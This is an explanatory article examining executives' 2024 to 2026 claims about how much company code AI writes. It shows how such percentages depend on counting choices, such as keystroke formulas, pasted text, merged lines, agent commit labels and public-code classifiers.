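# Executive claims in 2024 and 2025 that AI writes most code and has begun improving itself

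## What executives said about AI writing code, 2024 to 2025

On 29 October 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that artificial intelligence (AI) generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Over the following year, the heads of other technology companies made related claims. Satya Nadella of Microsoft estimated how much of his company's code AI had written, Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic forecast that AI would write 90% of code within months, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves. Most of the numbers in these statements are AI code shares, meaning the percentage of some body of code that a company credits to AI. This share depends on what the company counts and what it divides by.

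In the transcript of his October 2024 remarks, Pichai (2024) gives the figure in a passage about organising Google to move faster. He said that using AI for internal coding was "boosting productivity and efficiency" and helped engineers "do more and move faster", but he did not quantify either gain or explain how Google had calculated the one-quarter figure. He was speaking on an earnings call, where a company's executives present quarterly results and take questions from financial analysts. Writing in Fortune the next day, McKenna (2024) discussed the remark in the context of a complaint that technology companies used such calls to praise their spending on AI without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings. The share of code credited to AI is at best a partial answer to that complaint, since a company can credit much of its code to AI and still save little time or money.

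### How code gets written, reviewed and merged

Source code is text, in a language such as Python or C++, that tells a computer what to do. Companies keep it in shared repositories ("repos"), which also store the history of changes. To fix a fault or add a feature, a programmer edits and tests the code in a separate working copy called a branch. When the change seems ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add it to the shared code. Colleagues then read the proposal and may ask for corrections, a step called code review. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code. Programmers delete, rewrite or abandon a lot of code before it is merged, so AI's share of code counted as it is typed can differ from its share of merged code.

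Programmers use two kinds of AI tool to produce code. Code completion suggests the next characters or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. The programmer still decides what to build and sees each fragment as it arrives. A coding agent starts from a description of a task, then edits files and runs code and tests with little typing by a person. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) describes one such agent, in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. A programmer assigns it an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of faults and requests. The agent creates a branch, starts a virtual machine to work in, and submits a draft pull request with a log of what it did. Other agents can review the draft, and people can check it before it is merged.

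Pichai said that engineers "accepted" AI code, which could have come from a completion tool or an agent. Accepting a completion may mean pressing one key to add half a line, while accepting an agent's work may mean approving a pull request that changes many files.

The word "reviewed" has also become harder to interpret. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and gains if companies worry about review. The results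 also can't be applied to Google in particular. Still, they are reason enough to ask whether a person read the code counted in any recent company figure.

### The statements and their wording

Google's figure for autumn 2025 comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), the spring 2025 figure from Business Today's *30% of Microsoft's code is now AI-generated, says CEO Satya Nadella*, and the April 2026 figure from Jon Keegan of Sherwood News, who quotes a blog post by Pichai. Nadella and Zuckerberg spoke on stage at LlamaCon, a Meta event. *Welcome to LlamaCon 2025* (Zuckerberg and Nadella, 2025) is the recording, and GeekWire (2025) transcribed the main remarks. TechSpot reported the forecast by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Entries in the wording column without quotation marks are reported speech.

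| Date | Speaker and occasion | Wording | What the figure covers | Definition given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google, earnings call | "more than a quarter of all new code" | New code that engineers accepted | None | Pichai |
| Spring 2025 | Sundar Pichai, earnings call | More than 30% of new code | New code | None reported | Business Today |
| Early 2025 | Kevin Scott, Microsoft, public forecast | 95% of code by 2030 | Programming code in general | None reported | TechSpot |
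| 29 April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft, LlamaCon | "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today" | Existing code, if taken literally | None | GeekWire |
| 29 April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, LlamaCon | "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" | Llama development, within about a year | None | GeekWire |
| 29 October 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet, earnings call | "now nearly half of all code generated by AI" | Unclear, since "new" is missing | None | Alphabet |
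| 22 April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, blog post | 75% of new code, all of it "approved by engineers" | New code | None reported | Keegan |

### Google: from a quarter to three quarters

The share of Google's code written by AI tripled in eighteen months, if every figure measures the same thing. The company worded the autumn 2025 figure loosely. Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, gave it when an analyst asked where Alphabet could find savings to absorb its rising depreciation, the accounting charge for ageing equipment, which had grown 41% in a year to $5.6 billion in the quarter. Ashkenazi mentioned slower growth in staff numbers and better use of office space, then gave the code share as an example of productivity.

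Taken literally, her phrase means that AI wrote nearly half of all the code Google has. That cannot be right if AI's share of *new* code had been about 30% six months earlier. She was probably updating Pichai's series, because she referred to his remarks on an earlier call, and the press later read her that way. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the series for new code as 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. It omits the qualifiers "more than" and "nearly" from the earlier figures, and also from the latest, which Capacity (2026), reporting from Cloud Next, Google's conference for cloud customers, gives as "nearly 75%". Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, adds a figure of around 30% for 2025, which makes the rise look slow at first and then steep.

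A possible change in what Google counted matters more than rounding. Pichai did not mention agents in his 2024 statement, but by April 2026 he was describing engineers who worked with them, "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". Google's engineers had published a definition of the metric for their completion tool, but Pichai did not say whether his company-wide figure used it. If the early figures mainly count accepted completions and the later ones mainly count changes that agents wrote, part of the rise may come from the change in measurement.

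Google also did not say how much code was written in total. If AI's share rose from 25% to 75% while people wrote as much as before, total output tripled. If total output stayed level, people wrote a third as much as before. The percentages fit both cases and everything in between.

Google does not seem to have replaced the April 2026 figure since. A week after Cloud Next, in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) repeated the language about autonomous task forces and said engineers were "building at a faster velocity", but gave no percentage. In July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) again gave no code share. He said a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to finish two years' work in three months by having models refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does). That would be an eightfold acceleration, but the company chose this one team as its example,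 and the work was unfinished when he spoke.

On 21 October 2026, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* still used Google's April figure of 75%. It also cited a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because Sonar's respondents were estimating from their own experience, about an earlier year, and "significantly assisted" includes code that a person mostly wrote. EconoTimes points out that neither figure measures the share of AI-generated code across the industry.

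### Microsoft and Meta

Nadella's estimate is the least certain entry in the table, partly because his wording is unclear. His sentence went on to mention "some of our projects" and ended with "probably all written by software". GeekWire punctuates it so that the 20 to 30% applies to both the repositories and some projects. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code* takes him to mean that AI may have written some projects entirely, and also rounds the estimate up to one third. Techzine's *AI writes 30-40% of Microsoft code* gives an even higher range. Most of the headlines also omit Nadella's "maybe".

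He also spoke of code "inside of our repos", where Pichai had spoken of new code, and the difference is large. Suppose that a repository grows by a fraction *g* over some period, that AI writes a share *p* of the additions, and that AI wrote none of the older code. If nobody deletes anything, AI's share of the whole repository at the end is

*pg* / (1 + *g*).

If a repository grows by 10% and AI writes 30% of the new code, AI has written 2.7% of the repository. Even if AI wrote all the new code, its share would be only 9%, and the repository would have to grow by 25% for that share to reach 20%. Young projects can easily grow that fast, and Techzine reports that most of the AI-written code was for new projects. But the literal reading is hard to believe for a company with large, older C++ codebases. Nadella was more likely describing recent code, or a selection of projects.

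PC Gamer called the 30% figure "fuzzy at best" because code from completion tools can count as AI-generated. An unknown part of the 30% may therefore be text that a programmer was about to type anyway. The same article reports that Nadella praised AI-written Python but found AI-written C++ weaker, so a company-wide average depends in part on which languages its teams use.

Scott's forecast of 95% is much higher, but he qualified it more carefully. TechSpot quotes him saying that the figure "doesn't mean that the AI is doing the software engineering job" and that authorship would remain human. In his view, AI could write nearly all the code while people still decided what the software should do. Business Today applies the 95% to all code, while PC Gamer applies it to Microsoft's own code, which would be much easier to check.

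Zuckerberg told Nadella that he had no comparable number for Meta. He forecast that AI would do half the "development" within a year. Development is broader than writing code, since developing a model like Llama also involves choosing data, designing experiments and judging results. The year ended in April 2026, when Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for levels of AI-written code similar to Google's by the middle of the year. That target covered only code, so it doesn't show whether AI was doing half the development.

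### A present share, a forecast and a claim of self-improvement

In their LlamaCon conversation, Nadella estimated the share of code that AI was already writing, and Zuckerberg made a forecast. Zuckerberg also outlined plans for a future AI model that would build later versions of Llama, according to Tom's Hardware. Each of these three claims needs a different kind of evidence, though listeners could easily take them as parts of a single upward trend.

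A claim about how much of a company's code AI currently writes is true or false on the day someone makes it. Checking the claim requires a definition, a date and access to the company's records, and outsiders lack at least the records. Even if the AI share of Google's code was 75% in April 2026, that would not show that the figure for October 2024 was right.

Checking a forecast requires deciding in advance what counts as AI-written, whose code the forecast covers and when it falls due, then measuring the AI-written share on that date. Scott's forecast falls due in 2030. A forecast that comes true two years late was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and timing is most of the claim in a forecast like Amodei's.

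In the strong form of self-improvement, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which can then do the same. AI could write most of a company's code without improving itself, because it may be writing test files and settings pages while people do the research that makes the next model better. Evidence of self-improvement has to show that successor models were better, or arrived sooner, because of AI. That requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Pichai's remark that AI helps engineers "move faster" likewise requires comparing how fast they work with and without AI.

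A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure AI's effect. Researchers randomly choose which people work with AI, or which tasks are done with it, and compare the results with and without AI. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in skill, motivation and difficulty of work, so researchers can attribute to AI any difference larger than chance would explain.

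A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and it indicates how far luck could have moved a result. If a trial finds that AI cut working time by 20%, with an interval from a 35% cut to a 5% cut, the data point to a real saving of uncertain size. If the interval runs from a 45% cut to a 5% increase, the data are also compatible with no saving.

Randomizing whole companies is rarely practical, so economists use other methods. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that have just adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that have not. Completion-style assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not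 fully carry over into software output. With agents, code review limited the gains. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The design's weakness is that firms choose when to adopt. A firm that brings in agents just as it starts an ambitious project may see its output change for reasons unrelated to AI. The comparison is sound only if both groups of firms would have changed by the same amount without the new tool.

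## Counting AI-written code inside the editor

In June 2024, two Google engineers put AI's share of the company's new code at half, four months before Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of it. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) gave the formula behind their number in *AI in software engineering at Google*. They measured code completion with counts from the editor, the program in which programmers write and change code. An editor can log every keystroke, so it can separate the characters a person typed from those a model suggested and the person accepted.

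### From a keystroke to a percentage

Suppose a programmer working on an online shop types `total = `, which is eight characters including the spaces. The editor sends the code around the cursor to a language model, which suggests `sum(item.price for item in cart)`, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes an early version of Google's tool, in which the model read 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) around the cursor and typically answered in about 40 milliseconds. For some programming languages, other software then checked that the suggestion referred only to things that existed in the codebase.

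The editor's log now has 32 accepted characters and 8 typed ones, so AI's share of the line is 32/40, or 80%. The programmer then replaces the model's word "price" with "cost", the name used in the shop's data, deleting five characters and typing four. The finished line has 39 characters, of which 27 came from the model, so AI's share of the text is 69%. A log that only adds up accepted and typed characters now counts 32 accepted and 12 typed, which gives 73%. If the programmer deletes the whole line an hour later, none of the AI's text survives, but the log still gives 73%.

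A company can choose whether to subtract such later edits. Google's published formula does not subtract them, although the company logs corrections to suggestions and uses them to tune its models.

### Google's formula and the acceptance rate

If *A* is the number of characters that programmers accept from AI suggestions and *T* is the number they type by hand, Google's AI code share is

*A* / (*A* + *T*).

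Chandra and Tabachnyk note that the denominator leaves out pasted characters. They don't give a reason, but a plausible one is that pasted text is often existing code being moved rather than new code. By this formula the share was 50% in June 2024, meaning that Google's programmers accepted as many AI-suggested characters as they typed.

The same post gives an acceptance rate of 37%. Google counts a suggestion in this rate only if it stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the programmer was not typing. The threshold excludes suggestions that disappear before anyone can read them, which also raises the rate. If a tool displays 1,000 suggestions, 400 of them disappear too soon to count, and programmers accept 222 of the other 600, the acceptance rate is 37%. It would be 22% if all 1,000 counted.

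At a 37% acceptance rate, programmers rejected about 1.7 suggestions for every one they accepted. They had to read at least some of each rejected suggestion, and the code share doesn't count that time. Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote that with AI suggestions "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer", and that Google usually manages the trade-off between review time and the value of suggestions by setting targets for the acceptance rate. A team can meet such a target by hiding suggestions when the model's confidence is low, so the rate partly reflects a decision about when to show them.

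The acceptance rate and AI's share of code can change almost independently. In July 2022, Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported acceptance rates of 25% for single-line suggestions and 34% for longer ones, using the same 750-millisecond threshold. AI's share of new code was then about 3%. Between that post and the one in June 2024, the acceptance rate rose by at most a half, while the ratio of accepted AI characters to all other characters rose about 32-fold, from 3:97 to 1:1. Most of the growth must therefore have come from showing more suggestions or longer ones, unless Google changed how it counted. The 2022 post gives no formula, and its denominator may have included pasted text, but even if half of all text in 2022 was pasted, leaving it out would have raised the share only from 3% to 6%.

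### Half in June, a quarter in October

Pichai's "more than a quarter" and the 50% his engineers had already published almost certainly measure different things. Otherwise, it would be odd for a chief executive promoting his company's use of AI to give a figure half as large. Although 50% is literally "more than a quarter", Pichai can't have meant that, because in April 2025 he recalled the figure as 25% and said it had since passed 30%. Growth can't explain the gap, since the lower figure came later.

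Pasted text is one possible difference. Suppose that over some period Google's programmers accept 1,000 characters from AI, type 1,000 and paste 2,000. Without the pasted text, AI's share is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. With it, the share is 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%. More generally, if pasting supplies a fraction *q* of all the characters, then

share with pasted text = share without it × (1 − *q*).

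The share halves only if *q* is one half. In that case, figures of 50% and 25% could both be correct for the same work in the same month. This is not Google's own explanation, and Google has not said how much of its code is pasted in.

The gap could also arise if Pichai was counting code that programmers merged, since the engineers counted characters as they entered the editor. Deletions before merging lower AI's share only if programmers delete accepted text at a higher rate than the rest. For deletions alone to bring 50% down to 25%, accepted text would have to survive at a third of the rate of typed text, which seems extreme. Pasting and deletions together could explain the gap with less extreme assumptions. With 1,000 accepted, 1,000 typed and 1,000 pasted characters, AI's share starts at 33%, and it falls to 25% if accepted text survives at two thirds of the rate of the other text.

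Coverage may also matter, because the engineers could count only what happened in editors that had the completion tool, while a company-wide figure might also include code that scripts produced or people wrote elsewhere. If half of Google's new code came from such places and contained no AI text, the 50% measured in the editors would again become 25% for the company.

Leaving out pasted text can also hide AI's work. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a function and copies the answer into the editor has used AI, but the editor logs it as a paste. If 500 of the 2,000 pasted characters in the first example came from a chatbot, AI wrote 1,500 of the 4,000 characters, so its share was 37.5% rather than 50% or 25%.

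### What a count of characters misses

GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the completion tool Copilot, has studied whether accepted text lasts. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared measures of Copilot's use with how productive programmers felt. The acceptance rate explained those feelings better than measures of how long accepted text stayed in the code. This finding supports using acceptance to judge whether programmers like a tool, but gives little support for using it to claim who wrote a company's code, because a programmer can rewrite most of a suggestion and still feel faster for having had something to start from.

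Older software would have suggested some of the code that AI tools now supply. Editors offered completions long before language models, using rules and an index of the codebase. After a programmer types `item.`, such a system can list the item's fields and fill in `price`. Google's 2022 tool combined the two methods, and the language model reordered the older system's suggestions. For 28% of accepted completions, the model had raised the suggestion's rank. It is unclear whether Google counted these as AI text, because the published formula includes only AI-based suggestions and manual typing. If a programmer types 1,000 characters and accepts another 1,000, 200 of which the older system would have offered, AI added 800 of the 2,000 characters, or 40% rather than 50%.

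Boilerplate, which is code that a language or framework requires in much the same form every time, also raises the share. Examples include the declarations at the top of a file and functions that read or set a single value. Completion tools do well at boilerplate because it is predictable, and its length adds many characters to the count. A 500-character block counts as much as 500 one-character corrections, even though one such correction, like changing `<` to `<=`, may fix a fault that took someone a day to find.

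The count therefore measures typing much better than it measures decisions. In the shop example, the programmer decided that the page needed a total, chose which prices to add up and noticed the wrong field name, while AI supplied most of the characters. Seven, a co-founder of Amazon's coding assistant Q Developer, argues in *The 50% Question* that programmers used to think and type at the same time and that AI is separating the two. He calls Google's 50% "an input metric" and would rather know how long an idea takes to reach customers, or whether defect rates are falling.

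When AI was writing about 3% of new code at Google, Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared programmers who had single-line completion with a control group. The time between builds and tests was 6% shorter for programmers with the tool. That percentage is about twice the share of code AI was writing, which would be hard to explain if the tool only saved keystrokes.

The formula also leaves out AI work that does not come as code completions. By June 2024 Google's programmers were using AI to help resolve more than 8% of code review comments, and another tool adapted pasted code to the code around it. Chandra and Tabachnyk attribute about 2% of code in the editor to that second tool and report this share separately. The formula suits coding agents even less, because nobody accepts their text fragment by fragment. Their work is usually measured by counting lines.

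### Copilot's early percentages

GitHub had published shares of this kind since 2021, and they varied with the programmers and languages counted. Axios' *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant* (2021) reported that October that Copilot was suggesting 30% of newly written code. Axios then corrected the story and its headline because the figure held only for some languages. ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reported that when GitHub released Copilot to the general public in June 2022, the company put the share at more than 27% of users' code files on average and 40% for Python. The 30% and 27% figures can't be compared to judge whether the tool got worse, because the first covered selected languages and the second was an average.

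GitHub (2023) next reported an average of 46% across all languages, and 61% among programmers using Java. It gave no formula and did not explain why the Java figure was so much higher. One reason may be that Java is known for boilerplate, and the announcement promoted Copilot as a way to write less boilerplate by hand. The announcement also gives 46% as an average in its text but as a maximum in a chart description, which reads "up to 46% of all code".

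| Date | Tool | AI code share | Acceptance rate | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Copilot | 30% | Not given | New code in some languages | Axios |
| June 2022 | Copilot | Over 27%; Python 40% | 26% | Users' code files | ITPro |
| July 2022 | Google's internal tool | About 3% | 25% to 34% | New code, by characters, in eight languages | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
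| February 2023 | Copilot | 46%; Java 61% | Not given | Code of Copilot users | GitHub |
| June 2024 | Google's internal tool | 50% | 37% | Accepted and typed characters | Chandra and Tabachnyk |

In the summer of 2022, Copilot and Google's tool had similar acceptance rates, but the share of code GitHub attributed to AI was about nine times as large as Google's. Part of the gap may be real, because Google's single-line suggestions, which supplied most of its AI text, averaged only 21 characters when accepted, while Copilot could propose whole functions. Differences in counting may also contribute, since GitHub did not say whether its total included pasted text or how it decided that a file, or a portion of one, was "generated" by Copilot. The published figures are not detailed enough to separate the two effects.

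GitHub's figures cover people who had chosen to use Copilot, or whose employers had given it to them, so they can't be applied to programmers in general. Acceptance rates also varied among Copilot users. A later GitHub analysis, described in ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*, found that programmers with less previous activity on GitHub accepted 31.9% of suggestions, against 26.2% for the most experienced. A company with many junior programmers could therefore report a higher AI share than one with mostly senior staff, even if both used the same tool and formula.

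### Google's later descriptions of its figure

Pichai came closest to defining the company-wide figure on 24 April 2025, when an analyst asked how Google was using generative AI internally. In the transcript, Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he recalls saying that about "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and adds that the number is now "well over 30%". Checked-in code is merged code, so his figure covers a different stage from the one the engineers measured. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter for programmers, had taken Pichai's October 2024 phrase "reviewed and accepted by engineers" as evidence that no AI code reached Google's users without human review. His later wording suggests that "accepted" referred at least partly to programmers taking suggestions as they worked.

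"Involves" is still a vague word. Suppose programmers merge ten changes of 1,000 characters each, and three of them each contain one accepted AI suggestion of 50 characters. AI was involved in 30% of the changes and wrote 1.5% of the characters. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported the remark differently, as the share of employees who accepted AI-suggested code.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had described the figure differently in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published in February 2025. He remembered Pichai saying that AI models generated 25% of the characters Google was checking into its codebase, with human oversight. If Dean was right, the denominator was all merged text, including pasted characters, which gives 25% in the example above. But he prefaced this with "I think" and was recalling someone else's statement, so it is weak evidence for the pasted-text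 explanation.

Google has not published a formula for the company-wide series. The series reached about half in October 2025, sixteen months after the engineers reported half using their own formula. A chart combining the engineers' June 2024 figure with Pichai's figures would show AI's share falling by half and then taking more than a year to recover, which is probably not what happened.

Google may now have little reason to settle the matter. According to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026), Pichai said in October 2026 that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at the company, which was now tracking productivity and quality.

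## Counting code written by agents

Google's formula for completion tools doesn't work when a programmer hands a whole task to a coding agent. Suppose the programmer on the online shop opens a terminal, a text window for giving the computer commands, and types "add a discount code field to the checkout page and test it". The agent creates two files, changes three others and runs the tests, adding 400 lines. It writes them directly to disk, so the editor never displays a suggestion for the programmer to accept. The programmer then opens one of the files and types ten characters to improve an error message. The editor's log holds ten typed characters and no accepted ones, so the formula puts AI's share at 0%, although AI wrote almost the whole change.

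Counting every line an agent writes would exaggerate its share instead, since it may write 1,500 lines of failed attempts before producing 400 finished ones. Counting merged lines avoids both problems. Version-control software lists the lines each change adds and deletes, but someone still has to work out which of the added lines came from AI.

### Who wrote a merged line

The easiest evidence to collect is a label that the agent leaves behind. Programmers save their work in commits, batches of changes stored with an author's name, a date and a short message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the marks that about three dozen agents leave on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, tends to add a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message, below the name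 of the human author. Codex, OpenAI's agent, usually submits pull requests from branches whose names begin with "codex/". Completion tools leave no such marks, so a count of labels treats their output as human.

Agent-written commits often lack a label. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but users can turn this off, and Robbes and colleagues found projects whose written instructions forbid agents to sign. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent, such as a configuration file, had no labeled commits, though developers in some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it. A label also applies to a whole commit and does not show whether the programmer watched the agent closely or rewrote half of its code.

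A company that controls its programmers' tools can keep better records. Its agents can log each line they write, and software can then look for those lines in the merged change. This method counts AI-written code line by line, whether or not the agent signs the change. It misses code from tools that aren't logged, such as a chatbot in a browser. It also misses lines that a formatting program rewraps before the merge, unless the comparison ignores spacing and line breaks.

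The amount of code credited to AI depends partly on how edited code is counted. Suppose an agent writes a 100-line function, and a programmer then renames a variable that appears on 20 of the lines. A company that credits whole commits to AI would count all 100 lines, while one that credits only lines left exactly as the agent wrote them would count 80, even though the programmer made a single decision. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, respondents divided their code into three categories: fully generated by agents, written by themselves with some AI assistance, and written without AI. A respondent who took "fully" strictly would put the function in the middle category, so none of its lines would count as agent-written.

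### Anthropic's 80% and its footnote

Anthropic has given the best-documented figure of any company. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how far AI had taken over AI development, it reported that as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025, the share was "in the low single digits".

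Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the figure higher, at 90% or more. Anthropic explains in a footnote that their estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines that went into production, where they run the company's products and systems. It gives two other reasons to treat the 80% as cautious. The software that decides which lines are Claude's has gaps, and the unattributed lines include auto-generated code and other material that people did not write by hand.

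People therefore did not necessarily write all of the remaining fifth. Suppose the pipeline credits Claude with 80 of 100 merged lines. If conventional software generated ten of the others, Claude wrote 80 of the 90 lines that came from either Claude or a person, or 89%. If software generated five and the pipeline missed five of Claude's, Claude's share is 85 of 95, again 89%. Anthropic has not published the size of either group, so these examples show only that modest corrections could bring the production figure close to the leaders' 90%.

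The count can also overstate Claude's share, and the footnote doesn't discuss errors of that kind. When an agent splits a 2,000-line file into several smaller ones, version control may list nearly 2,000 new lines although nobody has written anything new. A count of merged lines includes these unless someone filters them out. An agent can also run a conventional code generator, and a simple pipeline might then count the generator's output as the agent's. The footnote also gives no rule for lines that a person edited after Claude wrote them. Claude's actual share could therefore be below 80%, even though that figure is, as Anthropic says, more conservative than the leaders' estimate.

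The earlier figure is probably less reliable than the later one. According to the same report, before coding agents existed, Anthropic's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into text editors. A pipeline that relies on agents' logs would count that code as written by people. Part of the jump after February 2025 may therefore reflect the arrival of a tool that kept records, but better records can't explain most of the jump. Even if AI's true share had been 20% at the start of 2025, it would still have quadrupled by May 2026.

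### One codebase, three percentages

A made-up example shows how much the result can depend on what is counted. In one month, a company merges 10,000 lines of code, of which an agent wrote 6,000, people wrote 2,000, and conventional generators produced 2,000. These generators, which programmers used long before language models existed, turn a specification into code by fixed rules. Given a description of a customer record, for example, one might produce the functions that read and save such records. That month, the agent also wrote 12,000 lines of unmerged one-off scripts to convert old files or plot test results.

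| What the company counts | Lines by AI | All lines counted | AI code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines, without generator output | 6,000 | 8,000 | 75% |
| Merged lines without generator output, plus one-off scripts | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |

In each row, people wrote the same 2,000 lines. The difference between 60% and 90% comes entirely from which lines the company counts. If it added the scripts but kept the generator output, the agent's share would be 18,000 of 22,000 lines, or 82%. If it counted all merged lines but its pipeline missed a tenth of the agent's work, the 60% would fall to 54%.

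Scripts have the largest effect, and it has no natural limit. If *a* is the number of merged lines by AI, *h* the number by people and *s* the number of lines in AI-written scripts, then the share in the last row is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *h* + *s*).

As *s* grows, the share approaches 100%, whatever happens to the merged code. Because agents make throwaway scripts quick and easy to produce, programmers have good reason to ask for more of them. A company could therefore report a rising share for years even if people and AI kept dividing the work on its products as before.

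Each row suits a different question. The 60% is relevant to the company's maintainers, who will be responsible for all 10,000 merged lines. Someone who wants to know how far AI has replaced hand-written code in the product should leave out the generators' output, because people didn't write that code by hand before AI either. The 90% comes closest to a programmer's experience of the month, but it is a poor guide to who built the product.

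### Classifying public code

Outsiders can't inspect a company's logs, but they can examine public code for signs of AI. In the preprint of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written from human-written Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To get AI examples that did the same jobs, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description.

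The classifier separated the two kinds well in tests. Given one AI function and one human function at random, it would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI's about 96% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues then corrected for its mistakes. If *d* is the fraction of functions that the classifier flags, *t* the fraction of AI functions it correctly flags and *f* the fraction of human functions it wrongly flags, the estimated AI share is

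(*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If the classifier flags 34% of functions, catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones, the estimated AI share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

The method gave an AI share of 30.1% for US programmers working on public GitHub projects in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. *Who is using AI to code?*, as published in Science (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), put the US share at 29%, based on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 programmers. The estimated share was about zero in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This supports the method, because a gradual change in human coding style would be unlikely to produce such increases.

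A classifier can catch unlabelled AI code, including code pasted from a chatbot. But Daniotti and colleagues kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so their count excludes small contributions, such as a completed half-line in an old function. The correction also assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on real code as in the tests. If programmers' edits make AI functions harder to recognise, so that the classifier catches 70% of them instead of 90%, then flagging 34% of functions implies a true share of 40%.

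The classifier was trained on AI code from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. It may do badly on code from 2026 agents, which use different models and often follow a project's own conventions. The estimate therefore best describes the period just before agents spread.

Daniotti and colleagues call their US figure "remarkably similar" to the rates claimed at Microsoft and Google. The resemblance only weakly supports the companies' numbers. The classifier counted whole functions in public Python projects and weighted them equally regardless of length, while the companies were describing private code in many languages and had not defined their methods.

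### Counting labelled commits

Commit labels gave a far lower figure than the classifier, for a later date. On 5 February 2026, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) wrote in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Claude Code was authoring 4% of public GitHub commits. They expected it to pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, also gave a figure of about 4% that month, as an example of available data on AI use in software development.

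The 4% figure covers only Claude Code, and presumably only the commits it signed. It also looks small because it counts commits rather than lines. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that in older projects the median commit with an AI label added 30 lines, compared with 10 for commits without one. If Claude Code's commits were on average three times as long as the rest, 4% of commits would contain 11% of the added lines.

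Unlabeled commits probably hide more code written by agents. The same team's *Agentic Much?* (2026) excludes ordinary bots, such as those that update dependencies, and counts every other unlabeled commit as human. The later paper suggests that this rule misclassifies a lot of code. Robbes and colleagues compared the older projects with about 12,800 that began after August 2025. In the newer projects, the median "human" commit added 29 lines, nearly three times as many as in the older ones. They found it implausible that people had suddenly become so prolific and concluded that agents had written many of these commits. That suspicion is reasonable, but commits in a new project may also be larger because there is little existing code to adjust.

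Among projects with signs of agent use, agents had already labeled close to 30% of commits in the median newer project, compared with about 10% in the median older one. These figures don't describe GitHub as a whole. Robbes and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines, and a project less than eight months old is more likely to reach those thresholds if agents are writing its code.

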